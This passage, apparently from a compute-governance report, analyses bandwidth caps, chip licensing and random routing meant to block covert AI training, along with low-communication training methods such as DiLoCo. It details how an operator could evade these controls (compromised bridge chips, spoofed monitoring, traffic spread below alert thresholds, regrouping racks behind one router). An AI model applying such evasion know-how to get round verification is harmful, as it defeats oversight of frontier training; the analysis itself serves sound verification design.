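A compromised chip in each pod could act as the same kind of bridge. An attacker who used switches instead would have to compromise at least one of the two leaf switches in each pod, or half of all leaf switches, but each could carry the traffic of 32 NICs. A licensing system that controls each chip separately is more robust in this respect, because an attacker has to defeat it on every chip.

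Some attacks don't require breaking any device. If only NVLink is capped, chips can still communicate through the server's CPU. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to PCIe connections as a deterrent, though this could also slow legitimate work. Permitted neighbours can also forward data, and training methods that need less communication can use the slow outside link.

The blogger struct (2024) compares proposals of this kind to digital rights management, which restricts the copying of films and games. In both cases the customer owns the equipment and has plenty of time to attack it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident but does not have to make it impossible, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations. For the bridge attack, the verifier would then have to notice 16 altered devices before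 the training run ends.

### How close the technology is

Ansari's paper reviews 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rates them on a four-point scale:

- *Currently deployable* means that functional prototypes or production systems exist.
- *Near-term* mechanisms need engineering work but no fundamental research.
- Mechanisms that *require R&D* are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.
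- *Speculative* mechanisms are concepts without a clear path to implementation.

Ansari places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms. By these definitions, a peer cap on the chip can rate no higher than "requires R&D" until someone builds a working prototype. A limit in a switch is closer to "near-term", because the filtering already exists and the remaining work is to take control of it away from the operator.

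Ansari reports that, according to RAND's analysis, the H100 already contains counters for NVLink and PCIe bandwidth, and additional logic could enforce maximum values set by a licence. This would be an on-chip bandwidth cap, since the counters measure how much data moves. Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest option against a determined opponent, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging.

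*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly distinguishes limits in the surrounding infrastructure from limits in the chip. It expects "modest near-term benefits" from fixed sets, especially from infrastructure limits that are quick to deploy. But it warns that these benefits may shrink rapidly as developers learn to train across slower connections.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), a more recent proposal, calls for chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow down only when necessary. This would control how fast a chip runs AI, whereas a fixed set controls which other chips it may communicate with. The paper criticises earlier proposals for focusing on people who should not have the chips, when the threat could also be a frontier model running on them. This is a fair criticism of the fixed set, which cannot be made stricter in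 an emergency. A regulator could tighten an adjustable cap, but only as quickly as the chips check for a new limit.

### Redesign time, chips already sold and legitimate clusters

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If a project started in late 2026, its chips would therefore reach widespread use between 2032 and 2034. Meanwhile, chip production may become less concentrated, which would make it harder to impose a common design.

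Governments could speed this up by giving manufacturers a commercial reason to act. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) recommends that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and promise to exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. It also recommends direct public funding for research. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, lists fixed sets and restricted bandwidth as possible features for such a scheme. These incentives could shorten the wait for a first product, but operators would still need years to replace their existing chips.

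An operator could build an unrestricted cluster from those existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that firmware updates could add offline licensing to existing chips within a year, if the chips have certain fairly common security features. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. A similar update could perhaps add a peer cap, though the paper's design covers only licences. An owner who wants to avoid either limit has a reason not to install the update.

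Old chips also become less important over time. O'Gara and colleagues cite growth of more than fourfold per year in the computing power used for the largest training runs. At that rate, a cluster that could handle the largest run today would provide less than 2% of the computing power needed for the largest run three years later. But the cluster could still train a model like today's, so this reply works only if the regulator is concerned with future frontier models.

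The objection about legitimate users is strongest against a fixed set imposed on all chips. Leading developers train on more than 100,000 chips, and a limit of 64 or 256 would stop them. The Commerce Department avoided this problem by proposing the limit as a condition for exempting exported chips, which would leave clusters in the United States unrestricted. Some buyers abroad might accept a restricted product if they could not otherwise get the chips. The agency did not assume that they would, and asked for comments about demand.

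A domestic rule would need a much higher limit or a way to make exceptions. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 is a precedent for a higher threshold. It required cloud providers to report clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 Gb/s. Reaching that computing threshold takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. The order required only reporting, and the government revoked it in January 2025.

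A regulator could grant exceptions to an adjustable cap by raising it for authorised developers. This is harder with network equipment because other users depend on it too, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to spare work unrelated to AI training. Exceptions also give considerable power to whoever controls the signing key, who could use it to enlarge one company's cluster or shut down another's. This would matter especially to foreign buyers if the US government owned the key, and Ansari counts such sovereignty concerns among the main threats to governing AI through computing power.

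## How low a bandwidth cap must be to block training

A pod's outside link has to be fast enough for inference (running a finished model to answer users' questions) but too slow for several pods to train a model together. Three proposals suggest limits ranging from 1 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s. All three rely on the fact that pods training together exchange gradients at every step, while a pod doing inference mostly receives and sends text.

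### Gradient bytes against token bytes

Suppose a model has P parameters, each gradient value takes up b bytes, and a training step lasts T seconds. Each pod then has to send P × b / T bytes per second to the other pods and receive the same amount. A pod of n GPUs doing inference, where each GPU handles r tokens per second and each token takes up c bytes, needs n × r × c bytes per second. A cap has to fit between the two, and the room for it is

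$$\text{gap} = \frac{P \times b \,/\, T}{n \times r \times c}$$

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the bandwidth needed for training and for inference with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per value, its gradients take up 1.342 TB. If a training step takes ten seconds, each pod needs 134 GB/s in each direction. For inference, they assume a rack of 72 GPUs, 10,000 tokens per second per GPU (roughly the most that SemiAnalysis has measured for this model) and two bytes per token. That comes to 1.44 MB/s, so training needs about 93,000 times as much bandwidth as inference.

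The table shows the effect at four link speeds. The slowdown is calculated on the assumption that the chips keep computing while the data moves, so each step lasts as long as the computation or the data transfer, whichever is slower.

| Outside link of a pod | One full gradient exchange | Slowdown with 10-second steps | Text tokens per second that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 27 seconds | 2.7 times | 25 billion |
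| 1 Gb/s | 3 hours | 1,100 times | 62.5 million |
| 1 MB/s | 15.5 days | 134,000 times | 500,000 |
| 1 Mb/s | 124 days | 1.1 million times | 62,500 |

In the first row, the whole pod shares a single 400 Gb/s link. Every GPU in an ordinary cluster has its own link, and with 72 such links the exchange would take less than half a second.

Any of the three lower speeds would stop ordinary training across pods. But developers can synchronise less often and compress what they send, as the next section describes, so a cap has to be low enough to block training that uses these methods too.

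### Three proposed caps

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, derives its 1 Mb/s cap from Llama 3.1 405B. The pod has 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the model during most of Meta's training run. The gradients take up about 810 GB and a step lasted 6.2 seconds, so each pod would need 131 GB/s in each direction to exchange them. That is about 1.5 million times the 85 kB/s that inference would need for incoming text, based on Meta's published speeds scaled up to 128 GPUs.

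Safety margins account for most of this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that an evader could exchange gradients 100 times less often and make each exchange 100 times smaller, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. They want even that run to take about 100 times as long as normal, which means a cap of 131 kB/s. They round this to 1 Mb/s, or 125 kB/s, about one and a half times what legitimate text inference needs. They describe the combined 10,000-fold saving as a rough estimate, partly because the compression result comes from fine-tuning an existing model rather than training a new one.

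Pods could also use pipeline parallelism, in which they exchange activations instead of gradients. In one example, 128 pods each hold one stage of a very deep but narrow model. At 1 Mb/s, only 12.5 tokens per second could pass from one stage to the next. Even if compression raised this to 1,250, the run would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's, which processed 2.6 million tokens per second.

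Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 MB/s between servers, based on an experiment in which each server had two GPUs. They chose the number mainly by comparing graphs of training and inference traffic, and say a better method is needed.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) recommends the highest cap, 1 Gb/s in each direction for a rack of 72 GPUs, averaged over one minute. Lucid sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

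| Proposal | Group | Cap per direction | Cap per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 GPUs | 1 Mb/s | 0.008 Mb/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 GPUs | 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) | 4 Mb/s |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GPUs | 1 Gb/s | 14 Mb/s |

Per GPU, Lucid allows almost 1,800 times as much traffic as Scher and Thiergart. The middle figure depends heavily on group size. If the 1 MB/s cap applied to a rack of 72 GPUs, it would allow 0.11 Mb/s per GPU.

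The estimates differ partly because inference has become much faster. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 85 kB/s corresponds to about 310 tokens per second per GPU, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume 10,000. Inference is faster because DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, and because the hardware is newer.

Both of the stricter caps are below what a busy rack needs for text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that need at 1.44 MB/s, which exceeds their own 1 MB/s limit. Applying Scher and Thiergart's method to DeepSeek-R1 gives a cap of 134 kB/s, less than a tenth of the estimated need. On these figures, no cap can both slow the best evader 100-fold and leave honest users unaffected. Compressing the text might make the method workable, since Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit per token is achievable. At one bit, the rack would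 need only 90 kB/s. The ten-second step is also only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and a shorter step would widen the gap.

Images account for much of the remaining difference. Lucid calculates that a rack can read at most about 450,000 tokens per second, which for text means 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and other overhead. Images take up 50 to 150 bytes per token, compared with about four for text, so a rack reading images at full speed could take in 30 to 60 MB/s. Lucid roughly doubles the upper figure for headroom, which gives 125 MB/s (1 Gb/s).

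Lucid's cap can be this high because its design is meant to stop only the training of models about ten times larger than today's, and because it relies on two obstacles besides bandwidth.

### An experiment with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared training and inference on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each server had two Nvidia A100 GPUs, a 2020 model, which communicated at about 32 GB/s over PCIe instead of NVLink. A single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link connected the servers. On each server, a small program read the network counters and reported them to a central database every 15 seconds.

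The training tests were a 400-step fine-tuning run on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and a similar run on a small mixture-of-experts model. Both runs used full sharding across the two servers, and traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s.

For inference, they ran three models:

- **Text:** Llama 2 70B, on one server, generated answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Traffic averaged about 10 kB/s.
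- **Images:** Stable Diffusion XL produced pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Traffic peaked at about 700 kB/s.
- **Video:** Wan2.2 produced clips of about five seconds. Each clip took so long to compute that the network was idle most of the time, and there was less traffic than for images.

Training produced at least 100,000 times as much traffic as text inference, but the test setup widened this gap, which makes a cap look more practical. The text and image tests ran at one request every two seconds, with answers of around 500 words, so the whole server produced only a few hundred tokens per second, far below the rate of modern production hardware. Training with full sharding across a slow link also creates unusually heavy traffic, and an operator hiding a training run would avoid that method.

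The last run simulated a more careful operator. Each server trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B for 500 steps before the two averaged their results, a method called DiLoCo. Total traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was idle for most of the run, with occasional bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s. These bursts exceeded the monitoring system's 1 MB/s threshold, so it still raised an alert.

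### Alerts and hard caps

This result shows that an alert can catch DiLoCo when the operator doesn't try to hide the bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect that physically capping the link at 1 MB/s would keep forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but they don't report a run under such a cap.

Going by their traffic totals, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take 116 days to send at 1 MB/s. The DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take 28 hours, or less if the total counts both directions. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run must have lasted about an hour and a half, so the cap would slow the DiLoCo run by a factor of 20 at most. That is well below the 100-fold slowdown Scher and Thiergart aim for, and the operator could reduce the traffic further by compressing it.

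An alert has the opposite weakness, because the operator can avoid bursts by spreading each exchange over a longer period. Sarbakysh and Moskvin partly cover this with a second alert, which goes off when more than 2 GB crosses the link within an hour, an average of 0.56 MB/s. An operator who sent a steady 0.5 MB/s would stay below both thresholds and could exchange the 16 GB of gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model in about nine hours, or in just over five minutes with 100-fold compression.

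For DeepSeek-R1, the same compressed exchange would take seven and a half hours, enough time for about 2,700 training steps of ten seconds each. That is more than five times the 500 steps between exchanges in the experiment. A fixed threshold is therefore far stricter for large models than for small ones.

An alert gives a verifier evidence, but someone has to act on it before the training run ends. A hard cap slows the run without anyone intervening, but traffic that stays within the cap leaves no sign of a violation. A verifier who wanted both evidence and an automatic slowdown would need to record traffic as well as limit it.

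Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their prototype is far from a usable system. Their tests on four GPUs running small models provide little evidence about production clusters, where developers combine several kinds of parallelism. Sampling every 15 seconds could miss short bursts of traffic, which would then appear only in the hourly total. The program monitored the main Ethernet card and PCIe but not the management network or any additional cards.

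The most serious limit is that the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" because the operator could alter the reports. They suggest hardware attestation as a stronger option. It would have to show that the software covers every link between servers and that nobody has changed the numbers.

They also warn that some valuable training might not need much traffic between pods. Their examples are reinforcement learning, which is largely inference, and LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of a model's weights.

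### Lucid's combination of small pods and random routing

Lucid's first additional obstacle is memory. Its reference pod is a GB200 NVL72 rack with 13.5 TB of GPU memory. Lucid chose this size to serve a model like Anthropic's Claude Fable, which it estimates at 6 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 6 TB, leaving about 7 TB for the data of ongoing conversations.

Lucid assumes that training a model with 60 trillion parameters takes 8 bytes of memory per parameter. This is half the usual figure, so it favours the evader. The total of 480 TB would fill the GPU memory of 36 racks, or 16 racks if the evader also used their CPU memory. DiLoCo normally requires each pod to hold a complete copy of the model, but no pod could hold one this large. The evader would have to divide the model into stages and pass activations from rack to rack.

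The second obstacle is a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod. Pods can't address each other directly, and users can't choose a pod. If an evader disguises activations as a user's request, the activations will usually reach a rack that holds the wrong stage. That rack can't use them, but receiving them still uses up some of its bandwidth. Collecting results is easy, because a pod's output goes back to whoever sent the request.

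Lucid combines these effects in one formula for the penalty I, the factor by which the limits multiply the GPU-hours needed for a run:

$$I \ge \frac{\tau \times 2(S-1) \times b}{\beta \times f}$$

Here τ is the number of training tokens that an unrestricted rack would process per second (12,000 in Lucid's example). S is the number of stages, b is the number of bytes per token that cross each boundary between stages, and β is the cap. The fraction f is the share of racks that hold the stage that a message is meant for.

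With 16 stages, each token crosses 15 boundaries on the way forward and again on the way back. At 32 kB per crossing, that is almost 1 MB per token, so a rack would need to receive nearly 12 GB/s. The cap of 125 MB/s alone slows training about 94-fold. If the evader can compress activations to a quarter of their size, the slowdown falls to about 24-fold. Random routing sends only one message in 16 to a suitable rack, which multiplies the slowdown by 16, to roughly 380-fold. Lucid rounds this down to a minimum of 350-fold.

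Lucid puts the penalty for ordinary training methods much higher, at 1,000 or more. Its lowest estimate is 140, which assumes that compression works twice as well and the model is unusually narrow.

A penalty of this size would make a secret training run very expensive. Lucid's example run would normally take about 32,000 GPUs three months. At a 370-fold penalty, it would take 720,000 GPUs about four years and use $50 billion to $100 billion worth of computing time. Without the restrictions, the same 720,000 GPUs could finish it in about four days.

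Most of the advantage over a plain cap depends on the random router, and Lucid identifies a way around it. An operator that decides which racks belong to which router can put all the racks that hold one stage behind the same router. Every random choice is then correct, and the penalty can drop to about 25. Lucid therefore proposes that auditors randomly reassign racks from time to time. After each reassignment, the evader would need 30 to 70 hours per rack to move the stored data through the capped link.

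### Smaller models under Lucid's cap

The 350-fold figure applies only to models too large for one pod. A 671-billion-parameter model needs about 10.7 TB during training at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, so it would fit in one rack's GPU memory. Each rack could train its own copy, and the racks would only have to average their results occasionally. Random routing wouldn't interfere much with this, because every rack needs the same average and can use whatever part of it arrives.

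The cap would not interfere much either. Lucid cites a training run that reduced this kind of traffic about 400-fold, though that model had only about 10 billion parameters, so the saving may not carry over to the 671-billion-parameter model. If it did, the larger model's requirement would fall from 134 GB/s to about 336 MB/s. That is still above the cap, so the run would take about 2.7 times as long as normal. With the 10,000-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart assume, the run would need 13.4 MB/s, and the cap would not slow it.

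Lucid excludes models that fit into one pod from its claims, but adds that the router and the cap would still prevent "any efficient multi-pod scale-out" of such runs. These figures give reason to doubt that. At 1 Gb/s, the design could plausibly prevent a jump to much larger models but still allow many racks together to train one of DeepSeek-R1's size. The penalty also shrinks when the model being trained is only slightly larger than those a pod is built to serve.

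The estimates need checking. An AI research tool based on Anthropic's Claude generated the appendix that contains them, and Lucid describes its central claim about routing as a heuristic. The formula reproduces the published figures, which confirms the arithmetic but not the assumptions behind it. Nobody has yet built the design or tried to break it.

### Prototypes in network hardware

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan for outsiders to attack a first version of the company's system during an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid will fit two servers of eight H100s each with a programmable network card, a traffic limiter and randomised routing. The institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid in advance, and the results will be published even if they are negative.

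Sixteen GPUs are enough to test whether someone can disable the limiter or smuggle data past it, but they provide little evidence about the 350-fold penalty. If each server is one pod, there are only two pods, and a random router picks the right one half the time. Lucid's calculation assumes at least 100 pods. Lucid says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and the need to check each installation.

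A separate prototype puts the limit in DPUs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo built it in 2026, at the same time as their own work, and that it limits bandwidth at the level of the tray, the slide-in unit that holds a few of a rack's GPUs. Escape the City's *Amodo Design* describes Amodo as an engineering consultancy founded in 2013. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see the prototype as support for the idea but give no figures for its speed or resistance to attack.

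Like any limit in a DPU, a tray-level limit would not restrict NVLink traffic between trays and would have to cover the plain NICs as well.

The cost of a device also depends on where it is installed. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that devices that copy network traffic for a verifier to check would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre if installed on its links to the outside world. On the much faster links inside, they would cost about 0.2 to 1.5% as much. A bandwidth limiter could be cheaper because it doesn't have to record anything.

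Limiting only the outer links would still let the pods inside train together, so the limiter has to sit at the edge of each pod, on every network that reaches it. Cankaya points out that some data centres keep separate networks for computation, storage and management, while others share switches between them. The verifier also has to rule out hidden connections. A concealed radio link as fast as a 5G phone, around 500 Mb/s, would carry 500 times as much data as Scher and Thiergart's cap allows.

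### Loading a model through the cap

An honest operator's most immediate problem is loading the model into the pod. At 1 Mb/s, Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load. Even under Lucid's cap, a 6-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take more than 13 hours. Lucid's reference pod has 4 TB of fast storage, too little for that model's 6 TB, so a rack that lost power might have to load the weights again through the capped link.

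Scher and Thiergart would let the operator turn the pod's physical switch to its fast setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. This creates a loophole unless the fast connection is one-way. At 400 Gb/s, a pod could exchange all the gradients of a 671-billion-parameter model in 27 seconds. One exchange every 48 hours would move 62 times as much data as the 1 Mb/s cap allows in that time. The pods would have to train for about 17,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo experiment, so the result might be poor.

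Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that pods only need to receive data to load new weights, but also need to send it to train together. If the outgoing limit stayed at 1 Mb/s during the fast period, each pod would still need 124 days to send its uncompressed gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also propose routing new weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check the weights before passing them on. This check would reveal more about the model than a bandwidth limit does, so an operator might object.

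### Other costs to honest users

A low cap also restricts what a pod can produce. In the experiment, producing one image every two seconds created up to 700 kB/s of traffic, which suggests about 1.4 MB per image. At 1 Mb/s, a pod of 128 GPUs could send out one such image every 11 seconds. Lucid's cap would allow about 89 per second. Scher and Thiergart suggest that many pods could handle only text, while others handle images and video under closer supervision. Separate limits for each direction would let a pod read images without being able to produce them.

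Random routing also makes pods process the same text repeatedly. A model normally keeps intermediate results from a conversation so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new message. If the next message goes to a different pod, that pod won't have these results. The problem is worse for agents, which call tools such as a web browser many times during a task. If an agent with a context of 100,000 tokens made 50 tool calls, the pods would process five million tokens. Lucid includes the repeated text in its bandwidth estimate but says that the effect on performance needs more research.

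Under Lucid's design, tools also have to run outside the pod. The model can request a web search or a program run, but another machine has to carry it out and send the result back as a new request. Lucid considers this manageable for companies that already serve models through standard software. It expects much more disruption for developers who debug interactively, fine-tune models or run experimental code inside the pod.

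Researchers would therefore need computers outside the scheme. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that experiments account for a significant share of AI chip use, and that they did not test experiments or other uses such as weather simulation. A legitimate simulation may need as much communication between pods as a forbidden training run, and a verifier could not tell the two apart from the amount of traffic alone.

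## Training methods that need less communication

Bandwidth caps rely on the large gap between training and inference traffic, but the size of that gap depends on the training method. Since 2023, researchers have published methods that synchronise much less often and send much less data each time. The researchers mostly wanted to pool chips in different places or keep a run going when hardware fails, but their results also matter for how low a cap would have to be.

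### How DiLoCo works

Most of this work builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same parameters and receives its own share of the training text.
2. Each group trains alone for H inner steps. It uses AdamW, a standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters).
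3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from those it started with. The difference shows how its training has moved the model.
4. The groups average their differences. Only here do they need to communicate.
5. A second, outer optimiser applies the average to the starting parameters, and all groups begin the next round from the result.

For M groups, with θ as the shared starting parameters and θₘ as those of group m after its inner steps, the update is

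$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \text{OuterOpt}(\theta, \Delta)$$

If the outer optimiser only subtracted Δ, the result would be the average of the groups' models. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the earlier updates.

The averaged difference contains as many values as a gradient, so a single exchange is as large as in ordinary training. The saving comes from making it only once every H steps. If the groups also compress what they send by a factor C, traffic falls by a factor of H × C. The average bandwidth that each group needs, which was P × b / T in the previous section, then falls to

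$$\frac{P \times b}{H \times C \times T} \text{ bytes per second}$$

In the main experiment, eight groups trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged results every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data. Exchanging results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. The largest model in the study had only 400 million parameters.

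### Whether quality holds up at larger sizes

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on models of up to 10 billion parameters. The groups synchronised every 30 steps. The table gives DiLoCo's loss (prediction error) relative to that of ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

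| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty grows with the number of groups and, up to 2.4 billion parameters, shrinks as the model gets larger. It is less clear whether the penalty keeps shrinking beyond that size. The curves Charles and colleagues fitted to their smaller models imply that four groups should slightly outperform ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but the actual run was slightly worse.

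Small differences in loss can correspond to a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same data to estimate that going from one group to eight reduces quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 100 groups would need about two and a half times the compute of a normal run to match its quality, and 10,000 groups about six times. These figures extrapolate well beyond the eight groups in the data.

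Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth that larger models would need. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, ordinary training needs 324 Gb/s between groups to keep the chips busy half the time. Synchronising every 300 steps reduces this to 1.7 Gb/s. The simulation covers only speed, so it doesn't show that a model of this size would learn well if it synchronised so rarely.

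Basic DiLoCo still sends everything in one burst while the chips wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) split the model into fragments of three layers and synchronised the fragments at different times. They also let the chips keep training while data was on its way, and sent each value in 4 bits.

The test model had one billion parameters and was trained by two groups on 250 billion tokens with H = 100. The groups exchanged 11 TB in total, against 4,418 TB for ordinary training. This 400-fold saving matches the formula, with a factor of 100 from less frequent exchanges and a factor of 4 from sending 4 bits instead of 16. The DiLoCo model and the ordinarily trained model both ended with a loss of 2.45. The DiLoCo model did slightly better on two benchmarks and about two percentage points worse on a third.

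The parts of such a method may not work separately. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters using only the overlap of training and communication, without the fragments. Training became unstable and failed after 500 to 900 steps. Multiplying H by C therefore gives the saving in traffic but doesn't guarantee that the model will still learn.

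In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a further version from Google, the groups no longer wait for each other. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups send them in time and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. The team reports results comparable to those of ordinary training, including for mixture-of-experts models.

Google wanted to make training more reliable. Its actual experiments used thousands of chips, but it also simulated 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year. In the simulation, ordinary training made useful progress only 40% of the time, even when it could continue without the failed hardware. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised the figure to 86%. Large developers therefore have a reason to improve these methods whether or not anyone caps their networks, so a cap based on one year's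 methods may be too loose a few years later.

### Training runs over the internet

Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years at 60 Mb/s, its figure for a typical home upload speed. Several organisations have used low-communication methods to train smaller models over the internet.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best documented of the large runs. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. They alternated between computing for 20 minutes (30 steps) and exchanging results for about 70 seconds, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. *Covenant-72B* gives this figure for connections of at most 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads.

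Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It kept the rest in a buffer and added most of it to the next round's update. This is about 0.22 bits per parameter, or 73 times less than 16-bit gradients. (Lidin and colleagues give 146, measured against 32-bit gradients.) With H = 30, the total saving is about 2,200-fold. In deriving their 1 Mb/s cap, Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 10,000-fold saving, which is still more than this run achieved.

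The saving is smaller for incoming data. Each participant selects different values, so each has to download everyone else's update, and the volume grows with the number of participants, whereas in a ring all-reduce it would hardly grow. With 20 participants, each received about 220 times less data than in ordinary training.

The published speeds don't quite fit these sizes. One compressed update is about 2 GB, which takes 140 seconds to upload at 110 Mb/s, and downloading the other 19 updates takes ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. Perhaps the participants had faster connections than the stated limits. Even at those limits, the GPUs would have been computing about 60% of the time.

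The table compares three models trained over the internet with three trained in ordinary clusters. Lidin and colleagues tested all six in the same way. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The compute column uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Network | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MMLU | HellaSwag |
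|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| K2 Diamond | Cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
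| Llama 2 70B | Cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B is roughly level with K2 Diamond, which used slightly more compute. After further training for chat, Covenant-72B scored 64% on school mathematics, against 79% for K2's chat version. The models differ in their data and training recipes, so these comparisons don't show how much of any difference comes from the slow network. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B would compare less well with newer models.

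The two earlier runs did worse. INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with H = 100 and 8-bit values on up to 14 servers, which spent 8.3 minutes exchanging data after every 38 minutes of training. If the servers exchanged data in a ring, each sent about 300 Mb/s during the exchange. The model scored below Llama 2 7B, which had fewer parameters but was trained on twice as many tokens. Consilience, which used a different compression method, scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Its checkpoint comes from the first run of a continuing project.

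0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that it trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over 1 Gb/s connections in July 2025. In March 2026 the company began retraining the model publicly and promised to release the weights and benchmark results. The number of parameters alone doesn't show whether the original run lasted long enough to produce a useful model.

### The distance to frontier runs

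In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times less than the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so it did not close the gap. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

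Epoch AI doubts that they will. The largest active network it found achieved 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. Past volunteer computing projects and the Bitcoin network suggest that such networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth is unlikely to be the main obstacle and that gathering enough chips would be harder.

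Covenant-72B ran on about 160 GPUs at a time because its participants had roughly that many. The operator of a large data centre already has tens of thousands, so the 1,000-fold gap is not evidence that a cap would hold there. But a run with 20 groups also doesn't show that the same method would work with hundreds, which would lose more quality and require more downloads.

Frontier developers have so far had little need to train over slow links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first.

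### Why pod memory matters

DiLoCo reduces the traffic between groups, but each group still has to hold a complete copy of the model and its training state. In the streaming study, Douillard and colleagues count 4 bytes per parameter for the weights, 4 for the gradient, and 8 for the inner optimiser's two running averages. DiLoCo adds another 8 for the last shared version of the parameters and the outer optimiser's momentum.

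| Use | Bytes per parameter | Memory for 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with 8-bit weights | 1 | 0.7 TB |
| Inference with 16-bit weights | 2 | 1.3 TB |
| Ordinary training | 16 | 10.7 TB |
| DiLoCo | 24 | 16.1 TB |

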